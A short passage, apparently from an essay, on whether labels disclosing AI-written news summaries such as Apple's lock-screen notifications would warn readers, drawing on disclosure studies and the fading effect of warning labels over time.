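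A label could supply the missing warning. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) describes an experiment on disclosure with about 180 US participants and a control group of 45, but the participants read whole articles. Someone who glances at a lock screen may not notice Apple's italics and small print. The BBC's fear for its reputation is reasonable, but no researchers appear to have tested it by showing people a false machine-written headline under a publisher's name and asking whom they blame.

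If a warning label works as the word "Shocking!" did in the research, people will doubt the headline while they are looking at it but may believe it again two weeks later. Petrova raises this possibility for fact-checkers' labels, and it would apply equally to a notice that AI wrote a summary.
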